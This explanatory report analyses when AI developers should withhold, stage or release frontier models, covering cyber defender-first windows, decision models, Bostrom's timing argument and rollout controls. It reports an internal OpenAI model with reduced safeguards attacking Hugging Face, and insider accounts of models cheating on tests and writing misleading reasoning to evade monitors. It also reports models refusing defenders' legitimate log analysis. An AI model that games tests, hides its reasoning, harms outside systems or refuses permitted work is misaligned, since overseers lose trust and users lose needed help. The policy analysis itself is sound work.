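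The same formula can give very different results for members of the same programme. Anthropic said in June that it expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Suppose attackers would take nine months on average to find a substitute, and the window lasts three months. An organisation that repairs flaws in two weeks on average, which Anthropic reports as typical for serious flaws, has about a 95% chance of finishing in time. An overstretched open-source project that takes two years to repair a flaw and get users to install the repair has about a 10% chance.

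Commey compares four policies, using a score that adds up benefits, attacks prevented and harm done. He calculated it for 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations where it scores best | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate misuse, and many defenders who make good use of the model |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% | More misuse, but wide access still helps defenders |
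| Controlled access only | 18.3% | Severe misuse, and attackers who are slow to find substitutes |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% | Very little misuse |

These shares depend on the range of assumptions that Commey chose to test, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access comes out best 7.7% of the time with a narrow range but 32.3% with a wide one. He did not estimate any of the main quantities from data. His analysis is useful because it shows that each policy can be the best one, so anyone arguing for or against withholding has to say how fast each group can find a substitute and how much misuse to expect.

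Restrictions on AI models can also hinder defenders after an attack has succeeded. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, whose staff then wanted AI models to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. Commey reports that the commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers. This is one incident, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

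### A race between patches and attacks

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of release as a game with three players. The developer decides when each side gets a new model, and a defender and an attacker then race to repair or exploit the same software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and send it out, then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker can also study a released repair to work out what the flaw was.

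Each step has some probability of succeeding each week, and a better model raises that probability. The average times below are for a single flaw, calculated from the probabilities that Landolt and colleagues use for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and they assume the attacker does not copy a repair.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker is ready after | Defender sends out a repair after |
|---|---|---|
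| Neither side (embargo) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides (public release) | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only (early access) | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides have the same model, old or new, the attacker is ready before the defender has made a repair, and the defender finishes first only when given early access. In the full game, which has two flaws, the frequency of attacks is 0.34 with public release and 0.27 with early access. The best early-access period is 24 weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates at random, early access remained the best choice 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair of models.

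The game is heavily simplified. The defender sees everything the attacker has done so far, the attacker cares only about doing damage and ignores costs, and there are at most three flaws and one new model. The success rates are also estimates rather than measurements. Landolt and colleagues asked five versions of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, to estimate them from published test results.

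The most generous assumption is that the attacker cannot get a comparable model until the developer allows it. Commey's model drops this assumption, and GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview long before 168 days had passed, which suggests that he was right to drop it. OpenAI controlled access to GPT-5.5, so attackers could not use it freely, but the defenders' lead was much less secure than in the game.

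### Using the delay to prepare

An embargo does badly in this game partly because defenders can only continue as before during the extra time. Real defenders can use it to prepare. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made this case in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. She argued that no one can keep a dangerous capability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. But there is usually a period between the first model with the capability and the point when almost anyone can get it. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and thinks governments should use it to make society harder to hurt.

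Many defences don't need the withheld model. When Anthropic advised companies on preparing for models like Mythos Preview, it told them to install updates faster, require a second form of identification at login and keep thorough logs. It also sold a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public. Customers used the tool to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, over 20 times as many as the known open-source repairs that had come from Anthropic's own search by then. The customers' flaws may have been simpler, and they were fixing their own code without waiting for volunteers. Still, the comparison suggests that a shortage of people to make repairs was often a bigger obstacle than lack of access to the best model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also concluded that finding flaws was no longer the main bottleneck.

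Defenders can only use a buffer if they know they have one. Anthropic warned the industry what was coming when it announced Mythos Preview, and it says the announcement prompted many organisations to search their own code with public models. If it had kept the model secret, attackers would still have got similar models eventually, but most defenders would have had less reason to hurry.

How much the buffer helps also depends on its length. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, which is enough time for a software company to repair its worst flaws. A government would probably need several years to stockpile vaccines, check orders for synthetic DNA or monitor sewage for new viruses. Against biological threats, a short delay therefore helps mainly if the government has started preparing before the model exists.

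### Models that only the developer uses

Withholding a model from customers may not protect outsiders, because the model can still harm them while its developer uses it. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation traced the attack on Hugging Face mainly to IM1, a research model that only OpenAI's staff could use and that was running with reduced safeguards.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

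The interviewees gave two main reasons for concern. First, developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models have become better at cheating to pass, for instance by getting around a safety restriction. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models reportedly show less of that reasoning and sometimes write a misleading version of it.

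The interviewees are anonymous, and Mills doesn't give test results that would let outsiders judge how dangerous the models are. People who want development to slow down may also have been more willing to talk. But the companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models.

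One proposal is for companies to keep their most capable models internal and sell only products built with them. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse the models, but Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that researchers think testing and using models internally is risky too. Employees may give a model more freedom than any customer could, such as access to the company's code or to the computers that train its successor, and thieves might steal it. Fewer outsiders would also see how the model behaves and be able to expose problems, as ordinary users did with GPT-4o's flattery within days of its release.

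Using a withheld model internally can also widen the gap between the developer and everyone else. If a company withholds a model for a year but uses it to build two better ones, the public avoids some misuse during that year. But the company ends the year with much more capable systems, while the rest of society has no experience of living with the first one. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research on more capable ones is a small step towards limiting this.

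### Does withholding store up a larger jump?

Some people argue that holding back progress now will lead to a larger, more dangerous jump later. This is called an overhang. It occurs when one obstacle holds a technology back while everything else it needs keeps improving, so that removing the obstacle leads to a burst of progress. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) used the idea to argue for developing advanced AI sooner and releasing it gradually. It suggested that if developers waited, computing power would build up and progress would be more abrupt when they resumed.

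The argument applies differently to stopping training and to withholding finished models. Suppose developers stop training for six months, while the computing power they can afford keeps growing fourfold each year. Their first model after the pause can use twice the computing power they could have used at the start, but no more than they would have had without the pause. The pause therefore removes the models in between without making the next one more powerful than it would otherwise have been. On the same assumption, Anthropic's six-week delay would allow only about 17% more computing power.

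Computing power might also grow more slowly during a long pause. Developers pay for chips partly with revenue from customers and partly with money from investors who expect more revenue. Developers with nothing new to sell would probably buy fewer chips. Progress in algorithms is harder to slow, since researchers can keep improving them with small experiments.

There is little historical evidence for a large overhang after a pause. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies past technological change, looked for technologies whose progress had stalled and then quickly caught up with its old trend, but he found no clear example. His colleague Katja Grace reported in 2020 on 37 measures of technological progress and found ten jumps that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at once, such as the first nuclear weapons. These jumps generally came from new inventions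 or unusually ambitious projects, not from the end of a pause. AI may be different, because developers can apply extra computing power to a new model almost immediately, while shipbuilders need time to turn better steel into ships.

The halt in nuclear testing is a closer parallel to withholding finished models. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 but continued to design weapons. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, it set off dozens of bombs in about two months, including the largest ever exploded. A developer that keeps training models while withholding them could similarly surprise the public with several years of progress in one release.

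So far the actual cases have been much smaller. When OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers took one larger step instead of two smaller ones. Whether that is more dangerous depends on how much people would have learned from the step they missed. A very capable AI agent will be harder to supervise for an employer who has never used one than for an employer who has spent a year correcting a weaker one.

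A developer can reduce the surprise by telling people about the model it is withholding. Anthropic had published what Mythos Preview could do, so security teams could start preparing for its successors. In the autumn of 2026, the public also learned that an unreleased version of Claude had helped a mathematician produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Governments and companies get no practice with a model from an announcement like this, but they can learn roughly how far developers have moved ahead of public models.

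## When is waiting worth its cost?

People have to weigh the losses from waiting against what they learn in the meantime. A two-period model shows when waiting is worthwhile.

### Deploying, waiting and refusing

Suppose a technology would bring a benefit *b* in each of two periods. With probability *p* it is dangerous, in which case deploying it causes an irreversible loss *L*. The developer can deploy it now, refuse for good, or spend the first period on an assessment with detection power *d*. If the assessment finds the danger, the developer refuses. Otherwise it deploys the technology for the second period. The expected values are:

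- Deploy now: 2*b* − *pL*
- Wait: (1 − *pd*)*b* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L*
- Refuse: 0

Subtracting the value of deploying from the value of waiting shows that waiting is better when

*pdL* > *b*(1 + *pd*).

The left side is the expected loss the assessment prevents. The right side is the benefit lost during the first period, plus the second-period benefit lost when the assessment stops a dangerous technology.

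Let *b* be 1, *p* be 0.05 and *L* be 100. If the assessment finds half of all dangers (*d* = 0.5), the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 1.025, so waiting is better than deploying. If it finds only a tenth of them, the left side falls to 0.5 and the right side to 1.005, so deploying is better. The danger is the same in both cases, so a weak assessment undermines the case for a temporary wait, even when the possible loss is a hundred times the yearly benefit.

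The case for permanent refusal still stands. Refusing is better than deploying now when *pL* > 2*b*, which is true here because 5 is greater than 2. It is also better than waiting unless the assessment finds more than about 81% of dangers. So if the tests are nearly useless and the danger is great, that is a reason to refuse the technology rather than deploy it.

Two periods is a short life for a technology, and a wait of one period uses up half of it. If the technology would be useful for *N* periods, waiting for one of them beats deploying now when

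*pd*(*L* − (*N* − 1)*b*) > *b*.

| | Useful for 2 periods | Useful for 10 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −3.0 | 5.0 |
| Wait, *d* = 0.1 | −3.5 | 4.5 |
| Wait, *d* = 0.5 | −1.5 | 6.3 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

With ten periods, waiting is the best of the three choices once the assessment finds about 22% of dangers. With two periods, the assessment must find at least half of dangers for waiting to be best, whatever the stakes. A smaller possible loss makes deploying more attractive, and a larger one makes refusing more attractive. A medicine may stay in use for decades, so a year of trials forfeits a small share of its benefits. An AI model that a better one will replace after six months loses a third of its useful life to a two-month wait.

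In the model, the assessment never stops a safe technology. Suppose instead that it raises some false alarms, and the developer refuses to deploy after every alarm. In the ten-period example with *d* = 0.5, deploying now becomes better than waiting if the assessment stops more than about 15% of safe technologies. A test that finds many dangers by flagging almost everything may therefore be worth less than no test.

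### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a general version of this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that preserves a wild valley this year can still build on it next year, but it cannot restore the valley once it has built. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it has additional value, because the government can still act on what it learns. This is true even if the government is not averse to risk. Economists call this additional benefit "option value", or "quasi-option value" in Arrow and Fisher's sense.

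In the ten-period example, waiting is worth 4 if the developer learns nothing and about 6.3 if the assessment finds half of all dangers. The difference, about 2.3, is the option value, and the developer gives up one period's benefit, which is 1, to get it. If the assessment cannot detect any dangers, the option value is zero. Irreversibility makes it more important to learn before acting, but it does not justify a temporary wait if nobody will learn anything.

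Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies this reasoning to companies that buy AI systems. They may want to wait just because a better system is coming. Suppose a company that buys now would capture only 30% of later improvements, because it would have to rebuild its software to get the rest. If it waits, it has an 80% chance of finding a system worth buying next year. Faster progress then raises the value of waiting more than the value of buying now. The company can also run a small trial, which is better than waiting if the skills its staff gain are worth more than the trial costs. Tewari works for an investment firm, and the model is theoretical.

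### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists who study AI regulation disagree about how fast to adopt the technology, partly because they assume different things about how people learn of harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider a technology that could raise productivity in many sectors but might prove harmful. They assume that society learns about the risk over time and may be unable to give up the technology after adopting it. They conclude that it is best to adopt it slowly at first and then faster.

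The 2024 version of Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that if the harm would be large and proportional to a technology's productivity, society should adopt a fast-improving technology more slowly than a slow-improving one. The faster one offers greater benefits, but its potential harm grows just as quickly for anyone who cannot stop using it. Companies that do not bear all the harm adopt the technology too widely and too soon. A single rule for every sector helps but generally does not fully correct this. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the two economists tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

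Delaying a technology is less useful if people can discover its harms only by using it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that this generally favours faster adoption, particularly if people can reverse it, because a delay also postpones the discovery. The flattering version of GPT-4o fits his argument well, since OpenAI's tests missed the flattery and users noticed it.

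The ten-period example can include this kind of learning. Suppose laboratory tests find 10% of dangers, while a trial release to 5% of users for one period would reveal 60% of them and cause 5% of the possible loss. The trial followed by full release is then worth about 6.6, compared with 5 for deploying to everyone immediately and 4.5 for laboratory tests.

This result depends on the harm being proportional to the number of users. If a single user could cause the whole loss, for instance by starting an epidemic, the trial would reveal the danger only after the loss had occurred. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for faults such as flattery or bad medical advice, which harm people one at a time, and weakest for catastrophes.

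Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it down again. The company may know more than the regulator, but it is also too keen to scale up, because it gains more than society does from success or loses less from failure. They propose an adaptive speed limit.

1. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology at each date if it were in charge and had only its own information.
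2. It makes that level the legal maximum, and revises the maximum as evidence arrives.
3. The company may stay below the maximum without paying any penalty.

For example, a regulator might allow 100,000 users in the first three months and a million in the next three, but freeze the number if a serious incident occurs. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, within their model's assumptions, such a limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company learns and however eager it is to expand. The limit stops the company from expanding too fast. If the company goes more slowly than the limit allows, it must have a reason to be cautious, and a reason strong enough to slow an overeager company also justifies the slower pace for society.

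They also prove that the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar conclusion about quotas that tighten or loosen as the regulator learns.

The proof concerns the worst case, so another rule might do better on average. The regulator also still has to answer the hardest question, which is how likely the technology is to be dangerous and how much each step would reveal. If these assessments are weak, the limit will rarely move for a good reason.

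Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a tax on harm may be a poor alternative. Developers disagree about how dangerous their products are, and the regulator cannot observe what each one believes, so a tax that restrains a worried developer would not deter a confident one. They recommend that the regulator decide whether a product can be released immediately or needs a restricted trial first, and use the results of any trial to approve or withdraw it.

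Unclear rules can also discourage investment. Gans cites research that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law would be extended. A limit that changes with the evidence probably discourages less investment if companies know in advance what evidence will change it.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. His answer depends heavily on how much people value extra wealth once they are rich.

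How long a risky technology is worth using depends on how much people value extra income as they get richer. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people can stop using it at any time and keep the income they have reached. Let life at today's income be worth 6 units, and extinction zero. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to the value of life, the best time to stop is after 40 years, when incomes would be about 55 times as high and society would have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If extra income instead matters less and less, so that life can never be worth more than 7 units, the best time to stop is after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

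Both calculations start with the same growth, the same risk and the same value of life today. People may therefore agree about the technology but disagree about whether its risks are worth taking, because they value additional wealth differently. Bostrom (2026) notes in a summary of Jones's work that the total risk worth accepting increases greatly if AI can also prevent deaths. Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concentrates on that possibility.

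### Surgery for a fatal condition

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Some writers compare building it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for no good reason. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure most of what kills them.

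He considers only people who are alive now, and assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, the yearly risk of death would be about 0.07%, which implies about 1,400 more years of life. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching now then increases life expectancy if

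(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The threshold depends mainly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%. The threshold also depends on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. The formula in Bostrom's appendix discounts future years, and at his medium rate of 3% a year the threshold is about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for very little.

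A choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of waiting until the technology is safer. Bostrom therefore lets safety research reduce the risk by a constant percentage each year while people continue to die of other causes. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. To maximise life expectancy, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

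(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

or immediately if it is already lower. The table applies this formula to two starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay, starting risk 20% | Best delay, starting risk 50% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 50% |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

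Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, waiting a year removes half a percentage point of risk, while about 2.5% of people die during that year. If the risk falls by 90% a year, most of the improvement comes almost at once, so there is soon little to gain by waiting longer. The best launch date is latest at rates in between, when research keeps making worthwhile progress for years. But if the starting risk is extremely high and research achieves almost nothing, it is best never to launch.

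Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself instead of weaker predecessors. He suggests a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, another year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment.

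One version of the model includes safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Even such weak tests help a little, because developers repeat them as their safety work advances and can launch early after a run of passes or wait longer after failures. The gain disappears if the developer would launch regardless of the results.

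Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects. A temporary ban could become permanent, since there may always be a reason not to launch today. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

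In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper ignores future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. If humanity could last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about ten million years, provided that all years count equally. On that view, the deaths during a delay of a few decades are a terrible loss but a tiny part of what is at stake.

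Even a small concern for later generations lengthens the best delay. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for people alive now is 9.4 years, which leaves a risk of about 19%. If they would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

Bostrom has replied that he is working out what one moral view implies, and does not claim that view is the whole truth. He thinks it deserves some weight because governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. Governments do spend this way, but that does not show that present citizens are indifferent to whether humanity survives them.

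Häggström doubts that the calculation reflects even what people alive now want. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for people who are already alive. He argues that the wish to protect grandchildren, which favours delay, roughly cancels out the wish to save ageing parents.

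Consent is a separate problem. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, but a developer that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everybody. Häggström thinks the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population would be a reasonable condition for a launch, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. A vote would stop a few developers from deciding alone, though a healthy majority could still refuse a launch that was a dying minority's only hope.

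Averages also don't show who gains. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch, and that giving their interests extra weight would shorten the best delay. But his calculations assume that a successful launch extends everyone's life. If only one person in ten received the 1,400 years and the others kept their 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would fall from 97% to about 77%. Very few people would call a launch successful if it immediately killed 97% of people and gave the survivors 1,400 years each, but the method would approve it because the average would rise from 40 years to 42.

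Other critics question whether death is the worst outcome and whether superintelligence is the only way to avoid it. A launch could leave most people alive but under the permanent control of whoever owned the system, and the calculation does not count this as a loss. Ordinary medical research might also slow ageing, perhaps with the help of weaker AI. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer delay, and calculates the effect of a sudden fall in death rates. But he does not estimate how likely such progress is, so his main results could favour launching too early.

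The surgery analogy is useful because it includes the people who die while others wait. The 97% figure is a much less useful guide to policy because it combines an extreme assumption about life extension with a narrow view of what people value. Bostrom's point about the speed of safety research is more robust. However bad people think a catastrophe would be, a temporary delay helps only if the technology becomes safer or better understood before the delay ends.

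### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Bostrom treats the rate of safety progress as known, while Gan asks what a regulator can promise when that rate is unknown. In Gan's model, the regulator caps the monthly risk of losing control of AI and sets a deadline that keeps development from falling more than a year behind its normal schedule.

The model separates the risk per month of operating a system with a given capability from the risk per step of moving to a more capable one, however long the step takes. Gan compares the first to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain and the second to the danger of each stretch climbed.

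Slowing down increases the risk that builds up while a model operates, but does not by itself change the risk of each step. Suppose, for illustration, that operating a model carries a 1% risk each month and each of four steps carries a 5% risk. Taking the steps over one year gives a total risk of about 28%. Taking them over two years raises it to about 36%, because the steps are just as dangerous and the model operates for 12 more months. The slower path is safer only if people use the extra time to reduce the risk.

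Gan finds the same effect in a more detailed scenario. If safety research achieves nothing, requiring a developer to reserve minimum shares of its computing power for customers and safety research slows development and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring it to use older models for its research raises the chance by 16.8 points.

If safety research works, a delay can greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe. In the policy Gan studies most closely, the developer stops advancing for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. By then computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

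Customers would get nothing for 30 months, but the loss over five years is only 13% of the value of AI services, because most of that value comes later, when models are better and computing power is more plentiful. The model does not assign a monetary value to catastrophe, so readers cannot use it to judge whether the loss is worth accepting.

These results depend on assumptions that nobody has confirmed by measurement:

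- The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, for an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%.
- A month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later risk. Gan chose this figure to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that strict regulation would lower the risk to 40%.
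- The 8% assumes that research is 69% as productive as that, the lowest level at which this policy can respect both limits. At full productivity the risk would be 2%. Below 57%, no policy could keep both promises.
- Computing power doubles every six months, and developers obey the rules.

The ceiling alone guarantees much less safety than the 8% suggests. It allows a total risk of about 4.9% a month across three companies, which over 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. The scenario's figure is lower because the risk stays well below the ceiling for most of the period.

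Gan and Bostrom also differ on when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, the best time is at the start, when the current model is fairly harmless and everything researchers learn will protect later models. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later, the best time moves to the tenth of the 18 months. Bostrom prefers a late pause because he expects an even larger burst of progress once the final system exists. Evidence about whether safety methods developed on one model still work on its successors would help settle the disagreement.

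The table lists the assumptions that most often determine which choice comes out best in these models. It leaves out the effect of rivals.

| Question | Favours deploying now | Favours waiting | Favours refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the expected loss? | Small compared with the benefits | Large, but assessment or safety work can reduce it | Larger than all the benefits, and likely to stay so |
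| Can an assessment find the danger? | No, and the expected loss is small | Yes, with few false alarms | No, and the expected loss is large |
| How do people learn of the harm? | Through use, while it is small and reversible | Through tests or the passage of time | Only after an irreversible catastrophe |
| How long will the technology be useful? | Briefly, so a wait uses up much of its value | For a long time, so a wait costs a small share | Too briefly for its benefits to outweigh the expected loss |
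| How fast does safety research reduce the risk? | So slowly that waiting gains little, with a tolerable risk | Fast enough to beat the harm done by the delay | Hardly at all, with an extremely high risk |
| How much is extra wealth or life worth? | Nearly as much to people who already have plenty | Less to people who already have plenty | Too little to justify any serious risk of extinction |
| Whose interests count? | Mainly those of people who may die soon | Also those of young people and future generations | Mainly those of future generations, if the risk will never fall |

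## What lies between full release and none?

A developer can release a technology to a few people first, or with some functions switched off, and widen access as evidence comes in. Supporters of gradual deployment argue that it addresses the objections to both full release and withholding, because real use reveals problems that tests miss and some people get the benefits immediately.

How well partial release works depends on who gets access, in what order and for how long. Landolt and colleagues criticize the leading AI developers' safety frameworks for addressing whether to deploy a model but not when.

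### What a developer can limit

The developer of a hosted model can choose who uses it. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for example, is for people who defend computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), applicants must prove their identity, declare that their work is legal and accept restrictions on use. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to gain access.

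The developer can also give each group different functions. In August 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model, completed 1.5% of them. Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of the programme, removes the separate filters around that model, but this raised the figure only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and offered only to the upper tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95%. A developer may therefore have to train a separate version of the model to give trusted users a function.

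Blocking a function also blocks some harmless work. Anthropic set the filters on its Fable 5 model to stop many requests that were probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models.

Usage limits reduce the damage one account can do. A developer can cap the number of requests per hour, or the time an agent may work before a person has to check it. An attacker can get around a cap by opening more accounts, so caps work best with identity checks.

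Monitoring helps the developer find failures that other controls did not prevent. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks on the model's safeguards, and some customers dislike this retention. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added automatic monitors that can interrupt a task. A ChatGPT user can review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

The developer can withdraw access from one user, switch off one function, return to an earlier version or shut the model down. Returning to an earlier version is easiest if the developer has kept that version running.

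### A rollout in numbers

Suppose an AI assistant has a fault that seriously harms one user in 20,000 in every four weeks of use. Half of those harmed report it. At the end of each four-week stage, the developer checks for these reports and stops the rollout if it finds any.

With half of harms unreported, a release stage with *N* users has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that harms about 6 in *N* users, double the 3 in *N* given by the rule of three.

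| Stage | Users | Rarest fault it would probably reveal | Chance of revealing the example fault | Expected users harmed, if the rollout gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 17 | 0.25% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 22% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 92% | 5 |
| 4 | 1 million | 1 in 170,000 | Almost 100% | 50 |
| General release | 100 million | 1 in 17 million | Almost 100% | 5,000 |

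On average, the fault would harm about eight people before the developer stopped. If the developer skipped the third stage, the average would be about 39, because the fault would probably go undetected in the second stage and then reach a million users. An immediate general release would harm about 5,000 people in its first four weeks.

Stages help because it takes time to notice and act on a problem. If every report arrived immediately and the developer could stop the rollout immediately, even a general release would harm only about two people. Stages also work less well when few people report harm. If only 1% of those harmed reported it, the expected number harmed in the staged rollout would rise from eight to about 2,900, because the fault would have a 57% chance of reaching general release.

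During the 16 weeks before general release, the rollout gives its early groups less than 0.3% of the benefit that 100 million users would have had. Almost everyone waits as long as they would for a 16-week laboratory assessment, though the developer probably learns more from the rollout. The rollout preserves more of the benefit if the first users have the most to gain or can protect others, which is the idea behind defender-first windows such as the one for Mythos Preview.

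The example also assumes that early users resemble later ones. Vetted customers include few criminals, so little misuse in the first stage is weak evidence that misuse will stay low after a wider release.

### GPT-2 in 2019

Staged release of language models began with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model could continue almost any passage in fairly fluent English. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published only a small version with 124 million parameters and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion. It published one intermediate version in May, another in August, and the largest on 5 November.

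OpenAI used the nine months to study the model with outside researchers. In a survey at Cornell University, people gave text from the largest version an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the version published in May. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, but did not think this accurate enough to use alone.

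Other people had the same capability more than two months before OpenAI released its largest version. In August, six months after OpenAI's announcement, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had taken about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI's researchers reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. They concluded that staged release, combined with sharing models with selected partners, was likely to be an important part of publishing AI responsibly. Critics thought the company had exaggerated the danger to get attention. The lack of such evidence is compatible with either view, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The delay allowed time for studies that would not have been finished before a full release in February, and it did little harm because few people had an urgent use for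 the model.

### GPT-6 Astra's restricted functions

OpenAI combined several of these controls when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an internal first stage, in which the company restricted use of the model before letting more of its staff program with it. OpenAI based the monitoring system for customers on the one it had used internally.

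The first stage of release outside OpenAI was short. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes the company's plan to start with "a limited set of organizations" on 3 September and add paying ChatGPT users and programmers "over the coming days". Even this wait annoyed customers, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. A company can notice within a few days that its service keeps crashing, but it probably needs longer to discover that criminals have found a way to misuse it.

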